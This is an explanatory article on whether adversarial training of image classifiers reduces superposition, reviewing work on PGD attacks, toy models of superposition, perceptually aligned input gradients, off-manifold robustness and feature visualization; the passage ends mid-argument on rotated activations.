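# What the interpretability of adversarially trained vision models shows about superposition

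## What are adversarial training and superposition, and why might one affect the other?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "truck". Adversarial training, a technique from research on security and robust optimisation, makes a classifier resist small changes to a picture that are chosen to fool it. Superposition is a hypothesis from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute. According to this hypothesis, a layer can represent more properties of an image than it has dimensions. People find adversarially trained classifiers easier to interpret in several ways, and one proposed explanation is that the training reduces superposition.

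### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

A classifier passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called activations, with one entry for each neuron. In the convolutional networks common in vision, a neuron, or channel, applies the same pattern detector at every position in the image. The last layer outputs a score for each class. During training, a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

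The optimiser uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, and derivatives with respect to the pixels can be calculated in the same way. The input gradient is the derivative of a model's output with respect to each pixel. It has the shape of an image, and each value measures how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Anyone who has the input gradient can use it to attack the model with an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The limit consists of a norm, which measures the size of a change, and a perturbation size, usually written epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed. Under the L∞ norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, while under the L2 norm, the whole change, treated as a vector, may be no longer than ε.

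The quickest attack takes one step: it moves every pixel by epsilon in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tried this on a small network that read handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. On the perturbed digits its accuracy fell to 6.4%. Their remedy was to change what training aims at. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. They minimised the average loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce:

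min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss, E for the average over the data, and S for the set of allowed perturbations δ. The attacker solves the inner maximisation over δ, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation over θ.

The inner problem cannot be solved exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that works as follows.

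1. Start from a random point within epsilon of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at that point.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If any pixel has now moved further than epsilon from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection, written Π below.
5. Return to the second step, and stop after a set number of rounds.

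For an L∞ limit, one round is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

This climb may not end at the worst perturbation, because the loss has many local peaks. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks were far apart but had nearly the same loss, which suggests that a single run finds a perturbation nearly as bad as any a gradient-based attacker could find.

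Adversarial training then replaces each image in a training batch with its PGD-perturbed version, keeps the correct label and takes an ordinary optimisation step. Danskin's theorem shows that this step lowers the worst-case loss if the functions are smooth and the attack is exact. Neither condition holds for these networks, yet the loss fell steadily in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and an epsilon of 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The resulting robust model correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of images under a 20-step attack. A standard model, meaning one trained on unperturbed data, reached 95.2% on clean images. Robustness also required larger networks. Some small networks that could learn the task with standard training predicted the same class for every image after PGD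 training.

Those accuracies date from 2017, but Gorton and Lewis still described adversarial training as the dominant defence in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

### Features, superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents: fur, a wheel, a curve at a certain angle. The word is hard to pin down further. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, weighed three definitions and wrote with one in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this is slightly circular. Most work in the area adds the assumption that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activations. If feature i has direction vᵢ and is present with strength aᵢ, the activation vector h is the sum

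h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

A later layer can measure how strongly feature j is present by projecting h onto vⱼ. If the directions have length 1, the result is aⱼ plus the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over every other feature i that is present. This sum is interference, the false activation that features cause in one another because their directions overlap. There is no interference if all the directions are at right angles. But a layer with m dimensions has room for only m such directions, so representing more than m features, which is called superposition, requires some directions to overlap.

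A network might use superposition because most features are absent from most inputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest example. Two features, each either present or absent, share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, separates them again: ReLU(h) gives back the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second. This fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each appears independently in one image out of 20, both appear in one image out of 400. A layer that kept only the first feature would be wrong about the second in one image out of 20. Sharing therefore causes fewer errors, and its relative advantage grows as the features get rarer.

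The example also shows why Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition has two conditions. The directions must overlap, and some decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

Researchers usually notice superposition through polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, such as dog snouts and suspension bridges. A monosemantic neuron responds to a single kind of thing. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help represent more than one feature, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons. But a layer can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, and much of what follows depends on this.

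Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, "wheel" and "fur". If the wheel direction is (1, 0) and the fur direction is (0, 1), each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees changes wheel to (0.71, 0.71) and fur to (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now responds equally to wheels and fur, and anyone who collected the images that activate it most would call it polysemantic. Yet there are still no more features than dimensions, the two directions are still at right angles and so don't interfere, and rotating them back recovers the original arrangement.

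Some layers do nothing to discourage such a rotation. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), which looked for features in language models, points out that when nothing in the architecture singles out the neuron axes, we should expect polysemantic responses even without superposition. A ReLU does single them out, because it acts on each neuron separately. This encourages features to line up with neurons but does not force them to. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared in networks wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and regularisation that favoured sparse activity kept them there. When the survey appeared in September 2026, no one had measured how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from superposition and how much from rotation or accidents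 of training.

Neurons can therefore become easier to interpret in two ways. The network may represent fewer features per dimension, or it may represent the same number but align them more closely with individual neurons. A person inspecting the neurons would see the same improvement either way.

### How superposition makes a toy model vulnerable

The link to adversarial examples comes from the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. Their input is a list x of n made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions m and then tries to rebuild it with the same weights:

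h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a list of biases, and the loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. Because the experimenters made up the features, they know the right answer and can inspect every direction, which nobody can do in a real classifier.

What the model learns depends on sparsity. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, it gives the two most important features a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it keeps four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. The same model without the final ReLU never stores more features than it has dimensions. The ReLU, together with slightly negative biases, removes small amounts of interference, which lets the model store the extra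 features.

Elhage and colleagues measured the crowding by features per dimension, which is the sum of all squared weights in W divided by m. The sum roughly counts the features the model represents, because each of those has a direction of length close to 1, while a feature the model ignores has length close to 0.

Without superposition, the rebuilt value of the first feature depends only on the first input, so the weights from the inputs to that output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, and an attacker can also alter the first feature's rebuilt value by changing the other inputs. Elhage and colleagues then attacked the models, with an L2 limit of one tenth of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly because, with very sparse inputs, the ReLUs were at zero about 99% of the time and gave no gradient.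 They instead used algebra to find the best attack on each feature, then used the most harmful one. As sparsity rose and superposition formed, vulnerability increased more than threefold relative to a model without superposition, closely tracking the number of features per dimension.

Overlap between features can produce an effect of this size. For example, a model with no ReLU or bias might represent 100 features as directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions. According to a bound in Shi and colleagues' survey, the squared overlaps between d such directions in m dimensions, summed over all ordered pairs, total at least d(d − m)/m. In this example, the minimum is 100 × 80 / 20 = 400 across 9,900 pairs, or about 0.04 per pair. So even when the features are spread out as evenly as possible, each overlaps the others by about 0.2 in absolute value.

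Now let an attacker try to raise the readout of one feature. That readout is a weighted sum of the 100 inputs, with a weight of 1 on the feature itself and about 0.2, positive or negative, on each of the other 99. The best L2 attack points along these weights, and its effect is its own length multiplied by the length of the weight vector:

√(1 + 99 × 0.04) ≈ 2.2

With features at right angles, the weight vector has length 1, so the same attack budget does about 2.2 times as much damage to the crowded layer. The exact factor is √5, where 5 is the number of features per dimension. A perturbation of length 0.1 changes the target feature's own input by only 0.045 and each of the others by about 0.009, yet it moves the readout by 0.22, and four fifths of that movement comes from interference. Measured in squared error, as in the toy model's loss, the damage grows in direct proportion to features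 per dimension. The full model is more complicated because a ReLU with a negative bias blocks any push too weak to overcome the bias.

Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. They declined to estimate how much superposition contributes to adversarial vulnerability in practice, and noted that there were compelling theories of adversarial examples that don't mention superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) went some way beyond toy models in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, where they found attacks on image classifiers that follow the pattern of interference between classes. They hold that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

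### Looking for superposition in a real classifier

The toy model's measure of features per dimension has no direct equivalent in an ordinary classifier, because nobody knows the list of features and the sum of squared weights is no longer a count of them. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, doubling all the weights of one layer quadruples that layer's sum without changing any predicted class. The toy model avoids this problem only because it encodes and decodes with the same weights, which fixes their scale.

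The usual substitute is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a small language model, and others have since applied the method to vision models. The SAE turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z = ReLU(Ah + c), most of which should be zero, and rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + e. The columns of D are directions in activation space. Together they form a dictionary, which typically has several times as many entries as the layer has dimensions. A common loss is ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), where the first part penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance. L0 is the number of dictionary entries active on one input, or at one position in an image. A variant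 called TopK drops the activity penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, so L0 is at most k. Reconstruction generally improves with more active entries, so comparing two models' reconstruction errors is not very informative unless L0 is the same for both.

An SAE that works well doesn't prove superposition either. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* described features that lie in a rotated basis, and an SAE can find those too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, makes the general point that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features where there is no superposition.

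### From robust models to superposition

Elhage and colleagues described a "superposition maximalist stance", which takes the connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability as far as it goes. If superposition causes vulnerability, a network can become robust only by reducing superposition. Robust models should therefore represent fewer features and perform worse on clean data. They should also be easier to interpret, since neurons that carry fewer features can be cleaner. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried adversarial training on their toy models and found that it reduced superposition, though eliminating it required attacks 80% as large as the input. Gorton and Lewis later reported a reduction in toy models with more conventional attacks. The prediction is less certain for larger networks, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that whether adversarial training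 reduces or increases superposition depends on a network's capacity.

For reduced superposition to explain why adversarially trained models are easier to interpret, two things must be true. Adversarial training must make models robust at least partly by reducing the number of features per dimension, and that reduction must be what makes them easier to interpret. People can observe the training procedure and the resulting gradients, generated images and neurons, but nobody directly observes the steps that connect them.

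Neither follows automatically. In the worked example, a network could bring the factor of 2.2 down to 1 by keeping only 20 features at right angles. Or it could leave all 100 features where they are and change its earlier layers so that a small change in the pixels moves every feature less. This would make it more robust without changing its superposition. Neurons can also become easier to read while the number of features stays the same, as in the earlier example of the rotated wheel and fur features.

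Cleaner neurons support the superposition account over a rival only if they are more likely under superposition than under the rival. Seeing them multiplies the odds between the two accounts by the ratio of those probabilities. If the superposition account makes cleaner neurons 90% likely and the rival makes them 30% likely, seeing them triples the odds in favour of superposition. If the rival also makes them 90% likely, the odds stay the same, however striking the neurons look.

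The superposition account predicts the drop in clean accuracy, but Mądry and colleagues had observed that drop five years before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, and they had a different reason to expect it. A boundary that must keep clear of a whole box of perturbed images around each training image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images themselves, so a network of limited size may fit it less well. Both accounts also predict the observed need for bigger networks to achieve robustness, so these two observations give almost no reason to prefer one account over the other.

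There may also be other explanations for why adversarially trained models are more interpretable. Adversarial training may make a model discard non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on clean data but that a small perturbation can reverse. The remaining features could then be closer to the ones people use. This explanation can be compatible with the one based on superposition, since Elimadi (2026) proposes in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that discarding non-robust features is how adversarial training reduces superposition. Another possibility is that robust models become insensitive to changes that would take an image away from the distribution of natural images, so they remain sensitive only to changes a person would recognise.

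Adversarial training can make a model's input gradient easier to read even when the model has no superposition. Take a linear classifier that decides between two classes by a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights w. It has no hidden layer in which features could be superposed, and its input gradient is w, which can be drawn as an image. The worst L∞ perturbation of size ε shifts every pixel by ε against its weight, and so lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore penalizes every nonzero weight. If a pixel's average relation to the label is weaker than ε, the perturbation lowers the score through that pixel by more than the pixel raises it on average, so training pushes its weight towards zero. The remaining weights are on pixels with a strong relation to the label, and the gradient loses much of its speckle.

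## Why do the input gradients of robust classifiers look like the objects they classify?

When drawn as an image, the input gradient of a standard classifier usually looks like static, while that of a robust classifier often shows the outline of the object in the photograph. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, and they don't mention superposition in their main explanations for the alignment.

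### How researchers observed and measured the effect

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained standard and robust networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet with classes merged into broad groups such as "dog" and "insect". They trained the robust networks against PGD attacks with L∞ limits of 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for ImageNet, on pixel values from 0 to 1. They then plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of test images, only clipping and rescaling it. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other details that a person would think relevant, while the standard networks' gradients had no visible pattern. This was a judgement by eye, and the experiments were "only exploratory", but the gradients of ten randomly chosen images from each dataset showed the same contrast.

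Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on it. A saliency map is the gradient ∇Ψ(x) of the predicted class's score Ψ with respect to the image x. Their alignment measure is

α(x) = |x · ∇Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

which is the length of the image multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient. If a linear classifier scores images by w · x, the gradient is w and the formula becomes |w · x| / ‖w‖. That is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. A more robust linear classifier therefore has higher alignment by definition.

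Deep networks have no such guarantee, so Etmann and colleagues tested them. They trained with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient rather than with adversarial training, and varied the size of the penalty to get 16 MNIST models and a series of ImageNet models of differing robustness. They attacked 1,000 images per model. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though it levelled off on MNIST.

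Within a single ImageNet model, however, images farther from the decision boundary did not visibly tend to have better-aligned gradients. The dot product between image and normalised gradient had a median close to zero, so it was negative about as often as positive. The alignment formula takes the absolute value of this product, so higher median alignment on ImageNet means that the dot products spread further from zero in both directions. It does not establish that the gradient looks more like the photograph.

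The effect also appears in classifiers that owe their robustness to random noise. Randomized smoothing replaces a network f with its average output over noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

If the averaged scores favour one class clearly enough, the prediction provably stays the same within some L2 distance of x. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, smoothed a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network, trained on noisy ImageNet photographs but not on adversarial examples. They started from a photograph of one class and repeatedly moved its pixels along the gradient of another class's score, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. This produced a grainy version of the original with a standard network, but an image resembling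 the target class with the smoothed one. The procedure tended to produce a single object at σ = 1 and scattered pieces of the object around the image at σ = 0.25. Kaur and colleagues also judged their results by eye.

In a more recent, systematic study, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students with computer vision experience, without revealing which model had produced which map. The students rated on a five-point scale whether each map gave enough information to understand the model's decision. Maps from standard models averaged 2.08 and maps from adversarially trained models 2.99. The robust models' maps were also sparser, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when every pixel has the same weight and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it. On CIFAR-10, the index was 0.49 for standard models and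 0.68 for robust ones.

The students responded to more than sparsity. Bhusal and colleagues also tested adversarially trained models with a block that blurs the activations of an early layer. The maps from these models were no sparser (0.67 on CIFAR-10), yet the students gave them an average rating of 3.33. Some students had described the maps from ordinary adversarial training as sharp but incomplete. The higher ratings didn't reflect much gain in how accurately the maps described the model. When Bhusal and colleagues removed the pixels that the plain gradient marked as important, they found that the gradient identified pixels that mattered to the prediction about equally well in standard and adversarially trained models.

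A model's gradients can be "aligned" in the narrow sense of being recognisable to people even if the model does not sort images as a person would. Reznik and Sipper (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each. On images designed to make other models disagree, four robust classifiers predicted people's choices better than chance, but less accurately than the other participants' majority choice did. The same held for 17 further robust models.

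### A classifier with no hidden layer

Adversarial training can clean up the gradient of even a linear classifier, which has nowhere to superpose features. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier predicts the sign of w · x. The margin y(w · x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the worst L∞ attack lowers it by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Call the average of y·xᵢ the mean signal of pixel i. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of mean signal 1 still adds 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 to the average worst-case margin per unit of weight. A pixel of mean signal 0.05 adds 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, so any weight on it lowers that margin.

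Suppose an image has one strong pixel with a mean signal of 1 and 1,000 weak pixels with mean signals of ±0.05. Among weight vectors of a given length, the one proportional to these signals has the largest average margin on clean images. If the weights equal the signals, that margin is 1 + 1,000 × 0.05² = 3.5, of which the weak pixels contribute 2.5. An attack that can change each pixel by up to 0.1 lowers the average margin by 0.1 × (1 + 1,000 × 0.05) = 5.1, to −1.6.

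If we instead choose the weights to maximise the average margin under attack, the best vector of the same length puts all the weight on the strong pixel. Its margin is only 1.9 on clean images but 1.7 under attack. Because the gradient is w, the strong pixel's share of the total absolute gradient rises from 1/51, or about 2%, to 100%, and the speckle disappears.

Before adversarial training, the linear classifier's weights, (1, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05, …), have the same pattern as the weights (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy models with superposition. The small weights are interference in the toy models, but in the linear classifier they belong to pixels that help predict the label. Someone who sees only the gradient cannot tell whether interference or predictive pixels produced the speckle.

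Tsipras and colleagues observed this in practice with a linear classifier that separates fives from sevens in MNIST. Adversarial training with ε = 0.2 cut ‖w‖₁ from 41.08 to 13.69 and left weight only on pixels whose correlation with the label exceeded a threshold. Accuracy on attacked training images rose from about 14% to 76%. They also used standard training on a linear classifier restricted to the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, this classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

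The argument partly extends to networks with hidden layers. Over a small step, a network's output changes by roughly the gradient times the step, so an L∞ attack can change it by at most about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They analysed a close relative of adversarial training combined with weight decay, which penalises large weights. As the data and the hidden layer grow and the two penalties shrink at matched rates, the trained network approaches an optimal classifier. If several classifiers are equally accurate, it approaches one that minimises the average L1 norm of the input gradient plus a measure of complexity. For a linear classifier, this reduces to a penalty on the L1 and L2 norms of the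 weights. Because the hidden layer widens without limit in the proof, the result does not depend on a shortage of dimensions.

Their experiments went beyond the theorem, to an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Larger epsilons gave gradients with smaller L1 norms and more entries near zero. Even small epsilons had this effect, while accuracy stayed close to that of standard training.

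The choice of norm also mattered. An L1 penalty pushes small entries to zero, whereas an L2 penalty mostly shrinks large ones. Consistent with this, Lunk and colleagues found that L2 adversarial training did not raise Hoyer sparsity, a measure based on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm. This counts against superposition as the explanation of sparse gradients in particular. The attacks in the toy models had an L2 limit, and training against them reduced superposition. If reducing superposition made gradients sparse, L2 training should make them sparse too. But perceptual alignment must involve more than sparsity, since L2-trained networks also have recognisable gradients.

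### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation that covers all these training methods. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays. A common simplification treats them as a smooth surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, keep it on this surface, while others, such as added static, move it off.

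Srinivas and colleagues call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes much less for changes that leave the surface than for changes in general. For random noise u, with u_off the part of it perpendicular to the surface, they use the ratio

E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

They proved that, for very small noise, this ratio equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the surface. This is because a small step u changes the output by ∇f · u, and averaging the square of that change over noise in a set of directions gives the gradient's squared length in those directions. A model is therefore off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the surface. This equivalence fits a finding by Ganz and colleagues that training a model to have aligned gradients can make it more robust.

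For example, suppose images have just two pixels, and the two are equally bright in every natural image, so the surface is the diagonal line x₁ = x₂. One model computes 3x₁ − x₂ and another computes x₁ + x₂. Both give every natural image the same score, twice the brightness of either pixel, but their gradients are (3, −1) and (1, 1). The first gradient is the sum of (1, 1), which lies along the line, and (2, −2), which is perpendicular to it, so 80% of its squared length is off the surface. If an attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.1 and darkens the second by 0.1, the first model's score rises by 0.4 and the second model's score doesn't change.

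Standard training does not favour the second model, since the two have the same loss on all the data. Srinivas and Fleuret showed something similar for real classifiers in 2021. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) reports their finding that the gradients of a standard classifier can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Robust training does favour the second model, because a penalty on the squared length of the gradient is 10 for the first model and only 2 for the second. Srinivas and colleagues argue that robust training removes off-manifold sensitivity first, even though it penalises all directions equally, because reducing sensitivity along the surface increases the classification loss, while reducing it in other directions does not.

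A gradient that lies along the surface could still follow the background. To deal with this, Srinivas and colleagues considered the best possible classifier, one that knows the true distribution of images in each class. The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log probability with respect to the pixels, and it points towards the changes that would make an image more typical. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

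∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

so the best classifier's gradient is a combination of the classes' scores. Any part of the image that is unrelated to the class contributes equally to every score and cancels out. What remains covers only the parts that distinguish the classes. This cancellation needs a background that really is independent of the class, which many datasets lack.

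Nobody has access to the best classifier, so Srinivas and colleagues compared gradients with scores estimated by diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. They measured similarity with LPIPS, a metric that compares the activations two pictures produce in another network and matches human judgements of similarity well. On CIFAR-10, they trained 18-layer networks to many levels of robustness, using gradient penalties, random noise or L2 adversarial training. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and rebuilds it. This gave 128 on-surface directions out of the 3,072 in pixel space.

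With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to changes off the surface than to changes along it. As training for robustness got stronger, off-surface sensitivity fell steadily while on-surface sensitivity stayed about the same, and the gradients became more similar to the score. Past a certain point, on-surface sensitivity also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less similar to the score. This similarity therefore peaked at an intermediate level of robustness, whichever training method was used. The same decline appeared on small ImageNet images once the models were robust enough.

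In a further test, they added a letter "A" above or below each MNIST digit as a distractor unrelated to the label. A standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger in a robust network.

The peak is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the superposition account. If more robust networks have less superposition, and less superposition alone makes gradients recognisable, alignment should keep rising with robustness. The decline could plausibly occur because an excessively robust network has dropped so many features that it no longer represents the object properly, but this is an extra assumption. The off-manifold account links the decline directly to the measured loss of on-surface sensitivity. However, Srinivas and colleagues have no rigorous proof that robust training produces off-manifold robustness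 in deep networks, and their account does not explain how hidden layers achieve it. Static might raise many overlapping features a little at once, in which case reducing superposition would be one way for a network to become insensitive to static, and both explanations could be true.

### Sharper maps from unchanged networks

A more direct test is to improve the saliency map without changing the network. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) did this in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, after working out how gradients relate to decision boundaries. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of pixel space. The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the boundary that the local linear function would have if it extended beyond its region, but the real boundary may lie in another region and run in another direction. Wang and colleagues showed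 that if the gradient changes by at most λ per unit of distance, and the nearest boundary is at distance d, the gradient differs from the perpendicular to that boundary by at most λd. Smoother models therefore have gradients that are closer to perpendicular to their real boundaries.

In ImageNet networks, the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point found were on average 8.48 apart after standard training and 0.41 apart after L2 adversarial training with ε = 3. On CIFAR-10, the average distance fell from 59.9 to 1.23. These figures overstate the change in direction. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the gradients must have kept their original lengths, and some of the drop presumably comes from robust models having smaller gradients.

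Their comparison of saliency methods is more useful here. Using 1,500 ImageNet photographs, they measured what share of each map fell within a box around the object:

| Method | Standard network | Robust network (L2, ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Gradient averaged along the path to a nearby boundary | 0.54 | 0.74 |

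Adversarial training raised the plain gradient's share by 0.13. Averaging the standard network's gradient over noisy copies of the image raised it by 0.08, about 60% as much. This changed none of the network's weights, so it left any superposition in place. Averaging works because it cancels out speckle that differs from one noisy copy to the next. The gradient of a smoothed classifier is this same average, so part of what Kaur and colleagues saw may come from the averaging itself, although their base network had also trained on noisy images.

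Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes are a rough standard, since some miss part of the object and others include a lot of background. A second measure, based on how much the positive parts of the map overlapped the box, gave the plain gradient 0.33 in both networks. The robust network also kept its lead under every method in the table, so adversarial training has an effect that averaging over noise does not reproduce. That effect could involve superposition, but it could equally come from off-manifold robustness or from dropping weakly predictive patterns.

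The input gradient can't show which explanation is right, because it depends only on the function from pixels to scores, while superposition concerns how the hidden layers represent features. Recognisable gradients are about as likely under the rival explanations as under reduced superposition, so observing them barely changes the odds. The dependence on the norm and the decline at high robustness slightly favour the rival explanations, but only over a version of the superposition account in which only superposition affects the gradient.

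## What do images generated from robust models show about their internal units?

An input gradient describes how to make one small change to an image. Researchers can generate a new image by following the gradient for hundreds of steps, recalculating it each time. They can target a hidden unit or a whole layer instead of a class score. With robust models, these images often contain recognisable animals and textures, while with standard models they mostly look like noise. This suggests that units in robust models have clearer meanings, although a unit that responds to several different things can also produce a clear image of just one of them.

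### How feature visualization works

A feature visualization is an image made by optimising pixels to activate a chosen unit strongly. Starting from an image x₀, such as random noise, we look for the change δ that maximises R(x₀ + δ)ᵢ, where R(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x and i is the chosen unit. Gradient ascent does this approximately by following the input gradient of that activation while keeping the network's weights fixed.

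With a standard model, the unit's activation rises easily but the image stays meaningless. Each step adds some of the gradient to the image, so a speckled gradient produces a speckled image. The unit responds to this speckle, even though no photograph contains it.

One remedy, called jitter, shifts the image randomly by a few pixels before each step. Suppose the gradient contains alternating light and dark stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting by one pixel swaps light and dark, so steps taken at the two positions cancel. If the stripes are ten pixels wide, the shifted pattern still matches the original in nine out of ten pixel columns, so it survives. Small random rotations have a similar effect. Other methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or search only among images that a separate generative network can produce.

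In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) objected that such regularization adds outside information about what images should look like, which makes it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the model. Even with several of these techniques, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found no particularly meaningful ideas in the neurons of a standard GoogLeNet's last hidden layer.

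### Images from a robust network's last hidden layer

Engstrom and colleagues tried the same kind of optimization on robust networks without regularization. They trained ResNet-50s against L2 attacks with ε = 3, on ImageNet and on a version of it with nine broad classes. On the nine classes, the robust network classified 92.4% of clean images and 81.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for a standard network. They studied the last hidden layer, which reduces the 150,528 values of an image to 2,048 activations.

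In their first experiment, they tried to recover an image from its activations. They took a target photograph x₂ and a different starting image x₁, and looked for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With the standard network, the result often still looked like the starting photograph, and starting from noise produced nothing recognisable. With the robust network, the result resembled the target in its main features, whether the search started from noise or from another photograph. This also worked for photographs of classes not in the training data. The recovery is only approximate, and *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) notes that such images still look quite different from the originals when people view them directly.

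Engstrom and colleagues also limited how far the search could move from the starting image. In the standard network, an image very near the start could closely match the target's activations, but in the robust network a close match required a limit much larger than the ε used in training.

This can happen without any superposition. The earlier two-pixel models, 3x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂, each represent a single feature, brightness. Suppose the target is (0.5, 0.5), which scores 1 in both models, and the search starts from (0.1, 0.1), which scores 0.2 in both. Following the gradient of x₁ + x₂ until the score reaches 1 leads to the target itself. Following the gradient of 3x₁ − x₂ leads to (0.34, 0.02), which is not a natural image because its pixels are not equally bright. The second search also covers a shorter distance, 0.25 instead of 0.57, just as the standard network could match a target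 without moving far.

In their second experiment, Engstrom and colleagues interpolated between two photographs by averaging their activations, with weight λ on one and 1 − λ on the other, and searching for an image with the averaged activations. The search started from an average of the photographs' pixels, which looks like a double exposure with both objects faintly visible. The robust network gave plausible intermediate images, while the standard network's images still looked much like the pixel averages.

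Neither experiment says anything about single neurons, because both match the whole layer at once. If Q is any rotation of the activations, then

‖QR(x) − QR(x₂)‖₂ = ‖R(x) − R(x₂)‖₂

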